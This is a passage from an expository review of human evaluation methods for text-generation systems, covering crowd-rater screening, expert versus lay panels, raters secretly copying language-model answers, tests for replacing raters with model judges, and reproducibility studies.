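Screening can change the size of one system's lead over another or reverse their ranking. Suppose attentive raters would score system B 0.5 points above system A on average, but 40% of the panel scores without reading. If these careless raters give both systems the same average, the measured lead is only 0.3. Removing them restores the lead to 0.5, but B is ahead either way unless the sample is so small that chance decides the order. On average, screening can reverse the ranking only if the raters it removes prefer one system.

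To see which of these happens in practice, we need studies that compare the results from different kinds of raters as well as their agreement. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compares human stories with stories by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, so the human stories could be expected to score higher. The researchers took 200 writing prompts from a Reddit forum, each with a story by a forum user, and had GPT-2 write stories for the same prompts. They cut every story to at most 150 words. Three raters scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Each version of the task used new Mechanical Turk workers.

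### Platform filters

The team first tested filters on the human stories alone, adding one filter at a time. They then repeated the task on two more days with all the filters in place:

| Workers admitted | Coherence, average | Coherence, alpha | Relevance, average | Relevance, alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 3.92 | 0.02 | 3.66 | 0.13 |
| Approval rate above 90% | 4.07 | 0.06 | 3.67 | 0.07 |
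| Also at least 1,000 approved tasks | 3.85 | 0.08 | 3.60 | 0.18 |
| Also in an English-speaking country | 4.11 | 0.14 | 3.71 | 0.27 |
| Same filters, second day | 3.92 | −0.03 | 3.71 | 0.02 |
| Same filters, third day | 4.05 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 0.26 |

In the first four rows, alpha for coherence rises with every filter, but the rise could easily be due to chance. Most levels of filtering had only one run, and under identical rules alpha ranged from −0.03 to 0.14 across the three days, which is more than it varied across the four levels.

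The filtered workers also did not put the human stories reliably ahead of GPT-2's. Workers who had passed all the filters gave GPT-2's stories an average of 3.82 for coherence and 3.44 for relevance. The human stories lead by 0.29 and 0.27 on the first day's scores, but by only 0.10 for coherence on the second day's and 0.02 for relevance on the third day's. A team could reach a different conclusion about GPT-2 by running the task on another day. Unfiltered workers never scored the GPT-2 stories, so we can't tell from this study whether the filters widened the gap.

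Workers' location made a clearer difference. When the team kept the other filters but admitted only workers from outside the main English-speaking countries, the human-written stories averaged 3.45 for coherence and 3.25 for relevance, lower than in any row of the table. Approval rates are a weaker filter because employers rarely reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers have an approval rate of 98% or more.

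### Removing raters after the work

Many workers who passed the filters could not have read the stories. This doesn't show up in Mechanical Turk's recorded times, because workers open several tasks at once and the clock runs on all of them. One worker's recorded average was 360 seconds per story, but the median time between that worker's submissions was 13 seconds. The team removed everyone whose median was below 40 seconds, which eliminated 42% of the ratings on average and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. Even among workers with a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks, the rule removed 35% of the ratings.

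Karpinska's team reports scores before and after this step for the second day. The average coherence score rose from 3.92 to 4.33 and the average grammar score from 3.86 to 4.04, while relevance and likability barely changed. The human stories' lead over GPT-2 in coherence would grow from 0.10 to 0.51, but this comparison is fair only if fast workers are also removed from the GPT-2 ratings. Losing 42% of the ratings would also leave an average of 1.7 raters per story instead of three.

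A few prolific workers can decide the result. In some of Karpinska and colleagues' experiments, a handful of people rated more than half of the stories. *GENIE* (2021), a paper on a shared system for human evaluation, describes workers who met strict requirements, began with correct answers and then switched to arbitrary ones. These workers were few but could complete up to half of the tasks. The *GENIE* team identified them with test questions hidden among the tasks. Karpinska and colleagues recommend limiting the number of items per worker, which reduces the harm even if nobody identifies the careless workers.

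Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated the effect of careless votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. They took 55,000 published votes on 64 models, treated them as correct, and replaced a share of them with random votes. They followed the leaderboard positions of three models:

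| Model | Original votes | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places in opposite directions and swapped order. But random votes don't favor any model. A model that wins 60% of its comparisons would still win about 59% if coin tosses replaced a tenth of the votes, and the other models' win rates would move toward 50% in the same way. The changes in rank therefore come mainly from chance, which has more effect here because the three models together appear in fewer than 10% of the comparisons.

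To judge how much harm the careless votes do, we would also need to know how far the positions move with a new sample of honest voters. The simulation doesn't measure this, and nobody knows what share of real visitors vote carelessly. The simulation is good evidence that a difference of five places can be meaningless, but weaker evidence that screening the voters would fix the problem.

Screening raters by agreement would be difficult. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students were keen, had unlimited time and could ask the researchers for help. Across five aspects of quality and four pairs of models, their Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. A filter based on agreement could not have distinguished these students from people who clicked at random.

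Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the model rankings implied by each visitor's votes, since people tend to agree more about systems than about single answers. This could work for frequent voters, but someone who votes twice doesn't provide a ranking. *STABLEVAL* keeps every rater. Its model estimates each rater's reliability and carries the remaining uncertainty about each item into the systems' scores.

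### Tests and brief training

None of the studies in this section randomly assigned raters to take or skip a qualification test before judging the same systems, and a search found no study that did. Zhang and colleagues did not assign their workers at random either, and they looked mainly at agreement. Dugan and colleagues published agreement with and without the workers who failed their attention check, but this also doesn't show whether the conclusions about a system would change. The closest result to a before-and-after comparison on the same items comes from the second day of Karpinska's study, but it covers only the human-written stories.

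The evidence on brief training is better. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) showed Mechanical Turk workers short stories, news articles and recipes and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. All the workers were in the United States and had completed more than 1,000 tasks, with an acceptance rate above 95%. The team also excluded 445 people (18.6% of participants) who gave copied, vague or contradictory explanations.

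In the first experiment, 780 workers remained after two kinds of screening. Half judged a mix of human and GPT-2 text and were right 57.9% of the time. The other half judged a mix of human text and text from GPT-3, GPT-2's 2020 successor, and were right 49.9% of the time, so as a group they did no better than guessing.

The team then gave three kinds of training to 1,170 new workers, who judged the same GPT-3 and human texts. The training never took more than a few extra passages:

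| Training | Accuracy | Alpha for stories, news and recipes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.03, 0.05, 0.00 |
| Advice on what to look for | 52% | 0.11, 0.05, 0.07 |
| Three practice texts with answers | 55% | 0.06, 0.05, 0.06 |
| Three practice pairs with answers | 53% | 0.07, 0.08, 0.06 |

Only the practice texts significantly improved overall accuracy, and the improvement was not significant for any one kind of text. Clark and colleagues ran the trained groups after the untrained one, so a different mix of workers could explain part of the five-point gain.

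Higher agreement did not go with higher accuracy. Workers who read the advice before judging stories had the highest alpha, 0.11, but were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Workers who practiced on example stories had an alpha of 0.06 and were right 57% of the time. These alphas are too close together to rank the groups, but a team that chose its training by agreement would have chosen the advice.

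Practice did change what the workers looked at. In samples of their explanations, reasons about content rose from 25% to 50% of the total, and reasons about spelling, grammar and style fell from 47% to 33%. This change was sensible because GPT-3 rarely made grammar mistakes, but it was not enough to make the workers good at the task.

### Raters with experience of language models

Choosing raters by experience made a much larger difference than Clark's training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired five freelancers to read 60 articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Four of them did little better than chance. The fifth, who edited text from language models every day, was almost always right. The team then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, and all four did well:

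| Raters | Generated articles recognized | Human articles mistaken for generated |
|---|---|---|
| Four who don't use language models for writing | 57% | 52% |
| Five who often do | 93% | 3% |

A researcher using the first group would conclude that GPT-4o's articles pass as human, while one using the second would conclude that they are easy to spot. The first group rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, not far below the second group's 4.4, so self-reported confidence would be a poor way to screen raters.

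Nine people are a small sample, and one of them suggested the idea that the others then tested. The four later recruits provide better evidence. If experience made no difference, the chance that all four would do better than all four inexperienced raters would be 1 in 70. However, the recruits' work included editing and copywriting, so they may have done better because they were better readers in general rather than because they used language models.

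The five experienced raters went on to judge 240 more articles, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300. But the majority vote hid how badly one rater did on a newer model, o1-pro. This rater recognized 87% of GPT-4o's articles, 17% of o1-pro's, and none when the team told o1-pro to avoid the usual giveaways. The same rater would have passed a qualification test built from GPT-4o's articles and then missed most of o1-pro's, so a test of this kind needs new questions whenever the systems change.

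Recognizing a machine's writing is also a different skill from judging its quality. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), only some participants got feedback after each pair of texts on whether they had identified the author correctly. Participants with and without feedback both found the machine's text more readable in about 70% of pairs, so the feedback seems not to have changed which texts they found easier to read.

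### Teachers and professional translators

Karpinska's team also had three English teachers score all 400 stories. On average, they gave the human stories 4.38 for coherence and the GPT-2 stories 3.73. For relevance, the averages were 3.82 and 2.54. Neither the teachers nor the crowd workers found a clear difference in grammar, which was good in the GPT-2 stories. Three more teachers, hired through the freelance website Upwork, also scored the human stories higher for coherence, relevance and likability.

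The teachers reached the expected verdict even though their ratings agreed very little. Of the eight alphas for the first three teachers, one for each criterion and type of story, seven lay between −0.07 and 0.25. A team that required an alpha of 0.3 would have thrown out almost all of these ratings. When two of the teachers discussed 60 of their worst disagreements, one of them withdrew an earlier score in about 20% of cases, calling it a lapse. After the discussion, they agreed on 80% of the stories.

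The teachers spent more time on GPT-2's stories than on the human ones, 87 seconds compared with 70, because they tried to work out what the author had meant. The crowd workers spent less time on GPT-2's stories, 92 seconds compared with 135 for the human ones on the first day. The teachers cost $187.50 for 200 stories, only $43.50 more than the crowd workers.

However, the groups differed in more than expertise. The same three teachers scored both the human and the GPT-2 stories, while different crowd workers scored each set, so differences in strictness between raters affected only the crowd's comparison. The teachers also read all the human stories first and said they had adjusted their scale when they reached GPT-2's, which may have changed the gap between their scores for the two sets.

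In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) compared crowd workers with professional translators on ten sets of English–German translations and ten sets of Chinese–English translations. Most came from systems in WMT 2020, an annual translation competition, but people produced three of the German sets and two of the English ones. Crowd workers gave each passage one score from 0 to 6, and three professionals scored it on the same scale. Three more professionals marked every error and how serious it was. The paper treats these error markings as the best standard available.

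The published rankings allow a simple comparison. The next table counts the pairs of translation sets that each group put in the same order as the professionals' error marks:

| Ratings | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 44 |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Original competition ratings | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |

The totals differ because the professionals tied one pair and the competition did not rate one set. A random ranking would match about half of the pairs, so the competition's Chinese–English ranking matched the professionals' no better than chance. The competition's organizers had already removed raters who failed quality control, but this clearly wasn't enough.

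In the German column, the crowd workers came closer to the professionals than the competition's raters did, even though the competition's raters were researchers and translators. A likely reason is that the crowd workers scored every passage from every system, while the competition averaged less than half a rating per passage and used different documents for different systems.

Some of the disagreement came from taste. Linguists had produced one of the German translations by paraphrasing an existing translation as freely as they could. The professionals ranked it third and the crowd workers fifth, and it came last in the competition's ranking. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. If so, tests for carelessness won't remove this disagreement, because careful raters can have the same preference.

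The crowd workers' average scores also varied less. For German, they ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. For Chinese–English, the professionals rated both human translations at least a quarter of a point above every system, but the crowd workers ranked one system above both.

Part of this may be noise. If single scores have a standard deviation of one point, one score for each of the 2,000 Chinese–English passages gives a standard error of about 0.03 for the difference between two systems. Several of the systems' average crowd scores differed by less than that. The professionals gave three scores per passage, so a fair test of expertise would collect three from the crowd as well.

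The choice of raters had already caused a dispute about a well-known result. In 2018, researchers reported, based on ratings from bilingual crowd workers, that a Chinese–English system had matched professional translators. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) questioned the choice of raters, the lack of surrounding context and the quality of the reference translations. It noted that the studies supporting the use of crowd workers had tested older and weaker systems, whose mistakes were presumably easier to notice.

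When the gap in quality is large, different kinds of professionals can reach the same conclusion. In *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022), both literary translators and a group of writers and editors who saw only the English strongly preferred human translations to Google Translate's.

### When trained writers and general readers disagree

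A study of recent models shows a clearer reversal. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programs in creative writing and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific, an online research panel. Each pair of excerpts had one by one of the writers and one by a language model, both in the style of the same famous author. Both groups read the same pairs without knowing which excerpt was which.

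The general readers were well screened. They needed a perfect acceptance record on Prolific and had to explain their choices. The team excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used a language model to write their explanations. The two groups chose the machine's excerpt as the better written one at these rates:

| Readers | Models given instructions and examples | Model also trained on the author's books |
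|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | 57% | 70% |

The first column follows from the published odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82. For these models, the two groups had opposite preferences, and chance is very unlikely to explain either result. Random clicking pulls a group's choices toward 50%, so it can't turn a preference for human writing into one for machine writing. The general readers' Fleiss' kappa was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the writers, but a group can have a clear average preference even when its members often disagree.

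*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) helps explain such conflicts. It looked for patterns in what readers value and found one group, mostly lay readers, who favor varied but accessible language. A qualification test that used the trained writers' answers as gold answers would reject many of these readers for their taste.

The writers were not neutral judges either. They had written the human excerpts, and although nobody judged their own, they may have recognized and valued a style they had learned in similar programs. But they preferred the machine's excerpts after the researchers had trained a model on the author's books, so loyalty to human writing can't fully explain their choices. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) used majority votes for the same kind of comparison. Experts and lay readers differed by 38.7 percentage points on the first kind of model, where the choice of panel decided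 the winner, and by 6.7 points on the second, where it hardly mattered.

### Changing the task instead of the raters

Karpinska's team found a remedy that required no new screening. They showed crowd workers the human story and GPT-2's story for the same prompt together and asked for separate scores. The workers were new but had passed the same filters as before. The next table gives the human stories' lead in each version of the study:

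| Raters and task | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one story at a time, lowest and highest of three days | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.31 |
| Crowd, both stories together | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 0.65 | 1.28 | 0.73 |

When crowd workers saw the stories in pairs, the lead in their ratings was about two thirds of the lead in the teachers' ratings on each criterion. Their agreement stayed poor, with no alpha above 0.20, so the coefficient alone would not have shown the improvement. Pairing also saved money, since the team paid $0.35 for a pair and $0.20 for a single story.

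The new design helps because the same person scores both texts, so differences in strictness cancel out, as Riley and colleagues also found for translations. The human story also gives workers a reference point for the other story. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, while most crowd workers scored only one or two. The study doesn't show whether a side-by-side task would work as well for two systems that are close in quality.

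How people read can matter too. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) compared professional translations of the openings of 15 recent novels with translations by a system built on a language model. Readers leaned toward the human version when they read whole excerpts, but the difference was significant only when they read closely. Close reading may not have changed anyone's preference, since a difference can become significant just because the evidence is more precise. Readers also often preferred whichever version they believed to be human, a bias that no attention check would detect.

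Another option is to have raters review the error marks. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to do this for news translations from 2023. Translators who reviewed their own marks deleted about a tenth of them and added between 30% and 41% more, so they had missed many errors the first time. The team also measured how often separate groups of raters agreed on which of two translations was better. After both groups had reviewed their own marks or a colleague's, agreement rose from about 53% to 57% for Chinese–English and from 57% to 65% for English–German.

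The gain is probably real, because the groups had not seen each other's marks, but the paper doesn't test whether it changes the ranking of the systems. Review also carries the risk that reviewers leave false errors in place. When the team planted false errors among the real ones, the typical reviewer left 9% of the planted errors unchanged in Chinese–English and 14% in English–German, but one professional left 79%.

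## Language models among the raters

Most of the checks described so far look for raters who don't read the texts. They can miss a paid rater who pastes each text into a chatbot and copies its answer, because the copied scores may look like those of an attentive person. Some teams use models openly, to replace some of their human raters or to reduce the number of texts that people have to read.

### Undisclosed use by paid raters

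A capable model can follow an instruction hidden in a text, score a damaged translation below the original and answer the questions in a qualification test. Raters who copy its answers can therefore pass these checks.

In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) report that two 2025 language models, Gemma3 and o3-mini, passed attention checks that most human raters failed. The team asked 124 Prolific workers, all native English speakers with approval rates above 90%, to compare short hotel advertisements written by a language model with longer descriptions of the hotels and mark any errors. Each worker judged eight advertisements and two attention checks, one of which praised the view across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of the workers passed, although the team had run three pilot studies and paid a bonus for passing.

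The result is not evidence that the workers used models, since anyone who copied from either of these two models would probably have passed. The workers' usual mistake was marking errors that did not exist. The company's experts reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. The team suspects that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long description marked it as unsupported.

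Schmidtová and colleagues concluded that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks with long texts and potentially subjective judgments. They still used the workers' ratings to test language models as judges, because they could not mark enough texts themselves. With two workers per advertisement and a 24% pass rate, filtering would have left only about 6% of the advertisements with both raters and 58% with none.

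*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 to find out how often they notice crowd workers using language models. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a model. These figures don't measure how many workers use models, because some use goes unnoticed and researchers who had met the problem may have been more likely to respond.

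Of these 44 researchers, 41 had expected the problem and 31 had taken precautions, most often warnings (68% of the 31) and attention checks (61%). Ten had taken none, and half of those ten didn't know what to do. After finding suspect answers, 57% of the 44 excluded at least some of them, while 14% kept some without special treatment.

The survey covers written answers, which offer more clues than ratings do because a numeric score has no style. The most common signs of language model use were a style typical of such models and unusually fast work, each named by 64% of the 44. Another sign, named by 32%, was very similar answers from several workers, which would appear as high agreement in a rating study.

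### Why copied answers can raise agreement

Raters who consult the same model make the same mistakes, and an agreement coefficient counts a shared mistake as agreement. Suppose three raters judge whether summaries contain a factual error, and half of the summaries do. Careful raters are right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently. The model is right 70% of the time and gives everyone who consults it the same answer.

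| Raters who copy the model | Expected kappa | Majority verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 90% |
| One | 0.28 | 86% |
| Two | 0.49 | 70% |
| Three | 1.00 | 70% |

When two of the three raters copy their verdicts from a language model, kappa is higher than with three careful people, but the verdicts are much worse. Dropping the rater who agrees least would remove the only person who read the summaries. Copying from a more accurate model could improve the verdicts, but the study would no longer measure what people think. If the team used the scores to check a model judge, it would partly be comparing models with each other.

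Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to score raters without gold answers when some may be copying. For yes-or-no questions, it works like this:

1. The team gets its own answers from a popular model and groups the items by those answers.
2. For each item a rater judged, the rater gains a point if another rater gave the same answer.
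3. The rater loses a point if the other rater gave that answer to a different item in the same group.
4. The rater's score is the average over many such comparisons.

A rater who copies the same model gives the same answer throughout a group, so the points gained and lost cancel out and the score is about 0. Random answers also score about 0. Careful raters score higher because they notice some of the same faults that the model missed. In the example, two careful raters would score 0.15. Without the grouping, they would score 0.18 and two copiers would score 0.50, so an ordinary agreement score would favor the copiers.

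The method assumes that the items are alike, that the raters are interchangeable, and that a careful answer and a model's answer are related only through the truth. To detect every kind of cheating, it also needs the team's model answers to account for nearly all of the similarity between copied answers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this on two sets of subjective labels with five models and found that it usually fails.

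When the team and the cheaters used the same model, careful people's answers still had more in common than copied answers did. This weaker condition is enough to detect people who copy or guess on some items and answer honestly on the rest, but not people who read a text and then mix their own opinion with the model's. In simulations with mixed groups of cheaters, the method was the most robust of those compared. The cheaters were artificial, so the results don't show how well the method would catch real ones.

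The method can fail on small panels because it needs at least two careful people who judged the same items. If two of three raters copy the model's answers, the careful one also scores 0, because nobody else judged the items independently. The method also becomes less sensitive as models improve. If the model in the example were right 95% of the time, two careful people would score only 0.03 with each other, which would be hard to distinguish from 0 with a hundred items.

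### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

A team that wants to use a model openly can test it first. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether the model represents the rest of a panel as well as one of its members does. For a panel of Ana, Ben and Cleo, the steps are:

1. All three people and the model judge the same items, usually 50 to 100.
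2. The team sets Ana aside and checks, for each item, whether her answer or the model's is closer to Ben's and Cleo's answers. Ties count for both.
3. It calculates how often the model does at least as well as Ana, and how often Ana does at least as well as the model.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the model's share is higher than Ana's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the model, and the suggested values are 0.2 if the raters are experts, 0.15 if they are trained and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
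5. The team does the same for Ben and Cleo and corrects for having run three tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters, which means two out of three.

The allowance can decide the result. Suppose the model is closer on 25 of 100 items, Ana is closer on 25 and they tie on 50. The model wins with the allowance for experts (p = 0.003) but loses with the allowance for crowd workers (p = 0.08).

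The test can run with two raters, but setting one aside leaves a single person as the standard, and the model could win by matching that person's quirks. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend at least three raters, so that there is some consensus to compare with. Even three provide little consensus. If Ben and Cleo disagree on a yes-or-no question, Ana and the model each match one of them whatever they answer, so the item is always a tie.

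When almost all items deserve the same score, a model can pass the test without being able to judge them. Calderon and colleagues ran it on the expert scores from SummEval. Without examples in the prompt, none of six models from 2024 passed overall, but Mistral-v3, one of the weakest, passed on consistency. For 89% of the summaries, most of the experts had given consistency a 5, and Mistral also gave nearly every summary a 5. Calderon and colleagues propose a correction that gives rare scores more weight.

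### What the 2026 version changes

The original test requires the same people to judge many of the same items, which rarely happens in crowdwork. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removes this requirement. It bootstraps the items and picks three human scores for each one drawn. It then copies these scores, replaces one of the three for each item with the model's score, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for both versions. The model passes if the replacement lowers alpha by less than a set margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

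The default margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha). If three people have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.56, and if they have an alpha of 0.20, it may fall to 0.12.

Omar and colleagues recommend about 100 items, panels of three and a human alpha of at least 0.2. In simulations with four possible answers and 100 items, the test accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the people. With 200 items, it accepted 98%. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate models. Yes-or-no questions need more items, since the test accepted only 82% of the more accurate models even with 200. Larger panels helped only slightly.

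The minimum alpha matters because a model can easily pass as a replacement for people who barely agree. A simulated model that answered at random never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but it passed 62% to 92% of the time when alpha was below 0.05.

The team also tested 18 models on 20 sets of human judgments. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default setup, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. The task mattered more than the model. All the models that judged restaurant reviews passed, and none passed when judging how persuasive a text was. On a set of images with known labels, 8 of the 9 setups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a right answer, but it can't show whether a model judges coherence well.

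A model that passes can take one person's place, but that is not enough to let it rank systems alone. Suppose the model favors one system's style as strongly as a typical person does. In the earlier calculation for systems A and B, where the variance for such preferences was 0.04, a single rater has a standard error of at least 0.28 however many articles it scores, which is larger than B's lead of 0.2.

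### How the human panel sets the standard

Both tests compare a model with whichever people are on the panel. Careless or unqualified raters make it easier for the model to win, and Calderon and colleagues warn that a team could choose weak raters on purpose. However, noisy ratings also make the result less certain, so a model no better than the raters may need more items to pass. Calderon and colleagues advise researchers to report human agreement and, if it is low, to use more items and an allowance below 0.1.

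The hotel study shows that low agreement between human raters is a weak standard for judging models. Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that no model matched the human baseline, but their figures for shorter descriptions are less clear. On a scale from 0 to 1, one human group's error marks had an agreement score of 0.11 with a second group's and 0.15 with GPT-4o's. The higher score is weak evidence in GPT-4o's favor, because the model marked about twice as many errors as either group and often gave nonsensical reasons.

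Screening can also determine which model passes. In the earlier example, 60% of raters always chose the more fluent of two summaries and 40% the more accurate one. The next table shows what happens to expected agreement when a model takes the place of one of three raters:

| Human panel | Kappa, three people | Kappa with a model that prefers accuracy | Kappa with a model that prefers fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
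| No qualification test | 0.04 | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| Test that rewards accuracy | 0.51 | 0.65 | −0.31 |
| Test that rewards fluency | 0.74 | −0.33 | 0.82 |

Either model can look like an excellent or terrible replacement for the human raters, depending on which test those raters took. The minimum alpha of 0.2 excludes the first panel but not the other two.

Calderon and colleagues also let a team give better raters more weight, for example based on qualification test scores. In a small panel, this can change how many raters the model must beat to pass. If Ana has twice the weight of either Ben or Cleo, the model can pass by beating her alone.

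Undisclosed model use by raters invalidates the comparison. If Ben and Cleo copied their answers from the model under test, the model matches them perfectly when Ana is set aside, and it ties with Ben or Cleo on every item when either is set aside. With any allowance above zero, the model wins all three comparisons. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that no test of this kind can detect mistakes that the model shares with the raters.

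The same problem affects the interpretation of a large comparison from political science. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated one yes-or-no classification task from each of 14 published studies, with 100 texts per task. The three authors, 13 models and 165 crowd workers all followed the same written rules. All but one older model agreed with the authors about as often as the authors agreed with each other. The models agreed less with the authors on tasks where the authors agreed less with each other. Crowd workers agreed with the authors substantially less than the models did.

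Models and people also tended to disagree about the same texts, and clearer rules raised agreement for both. Nakamura and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that a model's label is not wrong just because it differs from a person's. The experiment with clearer rules supports this, but similar levels of agreement don't rule out shared mistakes.

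The team also wrote the rules with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, which may have made the rules easier for models to apply. But the findings held for three studies with their original, more detailed rules. All the tasks used defined political categories, so the results may not apply to questions such as which summary reads better.

### How many human reviews are still needed

A team can use a model's scores to supplement human ones. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026), a model scores every item and people review a random sample. The estimate is the model's average over all items plus the average difference in the sample, human score minus model score. If B leads by 0.3 in the model's scores, but the model overstates that lead by 0.1 in the sample, the corrected lead is 0.2. Because the sample is random, the corrected estimate is right on average even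 if the model is poor.

The savings depend on *R*², the share of the variation in human scores that the model's scores predict. Suppose the team wants the precision of *T* human reviews and the model scores *N* items. Rearranging Kim's formula gives the number of human reviews needed:

*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N*/*T* − 1) / (1 − *R*²))

For the precision of 200 human reviews, the team needs:

| *R*² | Human reviews with 400 model scores | Human reviews with 2,000 model scores |
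|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 165 | 145 |
| 0.5 | 134 | 106 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 |

Each additional model score helps less, and with an *R*² of 0.7 the number never falls below 60. When Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-4o without examples, its scores correlated at 0.54 with the expert scores in SummEval, which is an *R*² of about 0.3. Newer models may do better, but predicting how much better people will find B's summary than A's is probably harder than predicting a single score.

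The team has to estimate *R*² in a pilot study, and a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If a pilot of 30 items gives an *R*² of 0.7, the 95% interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.85. With 2,000 model scores, the team could then need anywhere from 34 to 113 human reviews.

If the model predicts human scores better for some kinds of items than for others, people can review more of the items where it does worse. In Kim's example, *R*² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. The best division is 33 reviews in the first half and 61 in the second. This total of 94 is only slightly lower than the 102 or so needed when both halves are sampled at the same rate.

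Kim's formula estimates a human score and does not account for differences between raters. If one person supplies all 65 reviews, the corrected result estimates that person's opinion, so the team should spread the reviews over many people.

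## Repeating a small evaluation, and planning one whose screening can be checked

The most direct test of reliability is to run the same evaluation again with new raters. In the ReproHum project, laboratories in several countries do this for published evaluations of language systems. They report their results at ReproNLP, a series of shared tasks (events in which several teams work on the same problem).

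The ReproHum coordinators choose one criterion and one data set from a paper and obtain the materials from its authors. Two laboratories then repeat the experiment without consulting each other. If a detail is missing, the coordinators agree on a solution and both laboratories use it. In its first batch, the project tried to match the originals in every respect. It later gave this up as infeasible, and argued that a sound result should survive minor differences.

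The repeated studies are not a random sample. *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems* (Thomson and Belz, 2024) cites findings that only 5% of authors publish the details needed to repeat their evaluations and only 17% could supply them when asked. ReproHum therefore depends on unusually helpful authors, and a typical evaluation may be harder to reproduce.

### How ReproNLP measures closeness

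For a single score, such as a system's average rating, ReproNLP uses a coefficient of variation corrected for small samples. *RecourseBench* (2026), a benchmark from another field that uses the same measure, gives the formula:

CV* = (1 + 1/(4*n*)) × *s** / |*m*|

Here *n* is the number of studies including the original, *m* is the mean of their scores, and *s** is an unbiased estimate of the standard deviation. ReproNLP multiplies the result by 100. With two studies, CV* is almost exactly the difference between the two scores as a percentage of their mean.

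The published values also imply that ReproNLP first shifts each scale to start at 0. On a scale from 1 to 5, one system scored 4.71 for readability in the original study and 3.85 in the repetition. Subtracting 1 gives 3.71 and 2.85, which differ by 0.86 and have a mean of 3.28, so CV* is 26. In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) describe CV* values up to about 10 as good, up to about 30 as medium and higher values as poor.

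ReproNLP also correlates the two sets of system scores and counts how many pairs of systems keep their order. These measures can disagree with CV*. In the readability study, the new raters scored all three systems between 0.6 and 0.9 points lower, but put them in the same order. A stricter panel makes reproducibility look poor under CV*, although the strictness cancels out of comparisons between systems when the same people score every system. The order and the size of the gap matter more than CV* for a claim that B beats A.

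### The 2025 results

In 2025, laboratories submitted eight repetitions of six experiments:

| Experiment | Raters in the original | Systems | Average CV* | Pairs of systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | 4 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether paraphrases keep the meaning | unknown (120 in each repetition) | 4 | 4.1 | 6 of 6 in both repetitions |
| Readability of questions about children's stories | 5 | 3 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
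| Whether text keeps its meaning after a change of style | 6 | 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4 | 2 | 33.9 | 1 of 1 in one repetition, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Errors in definitions of scientific terms | 2 | 3 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

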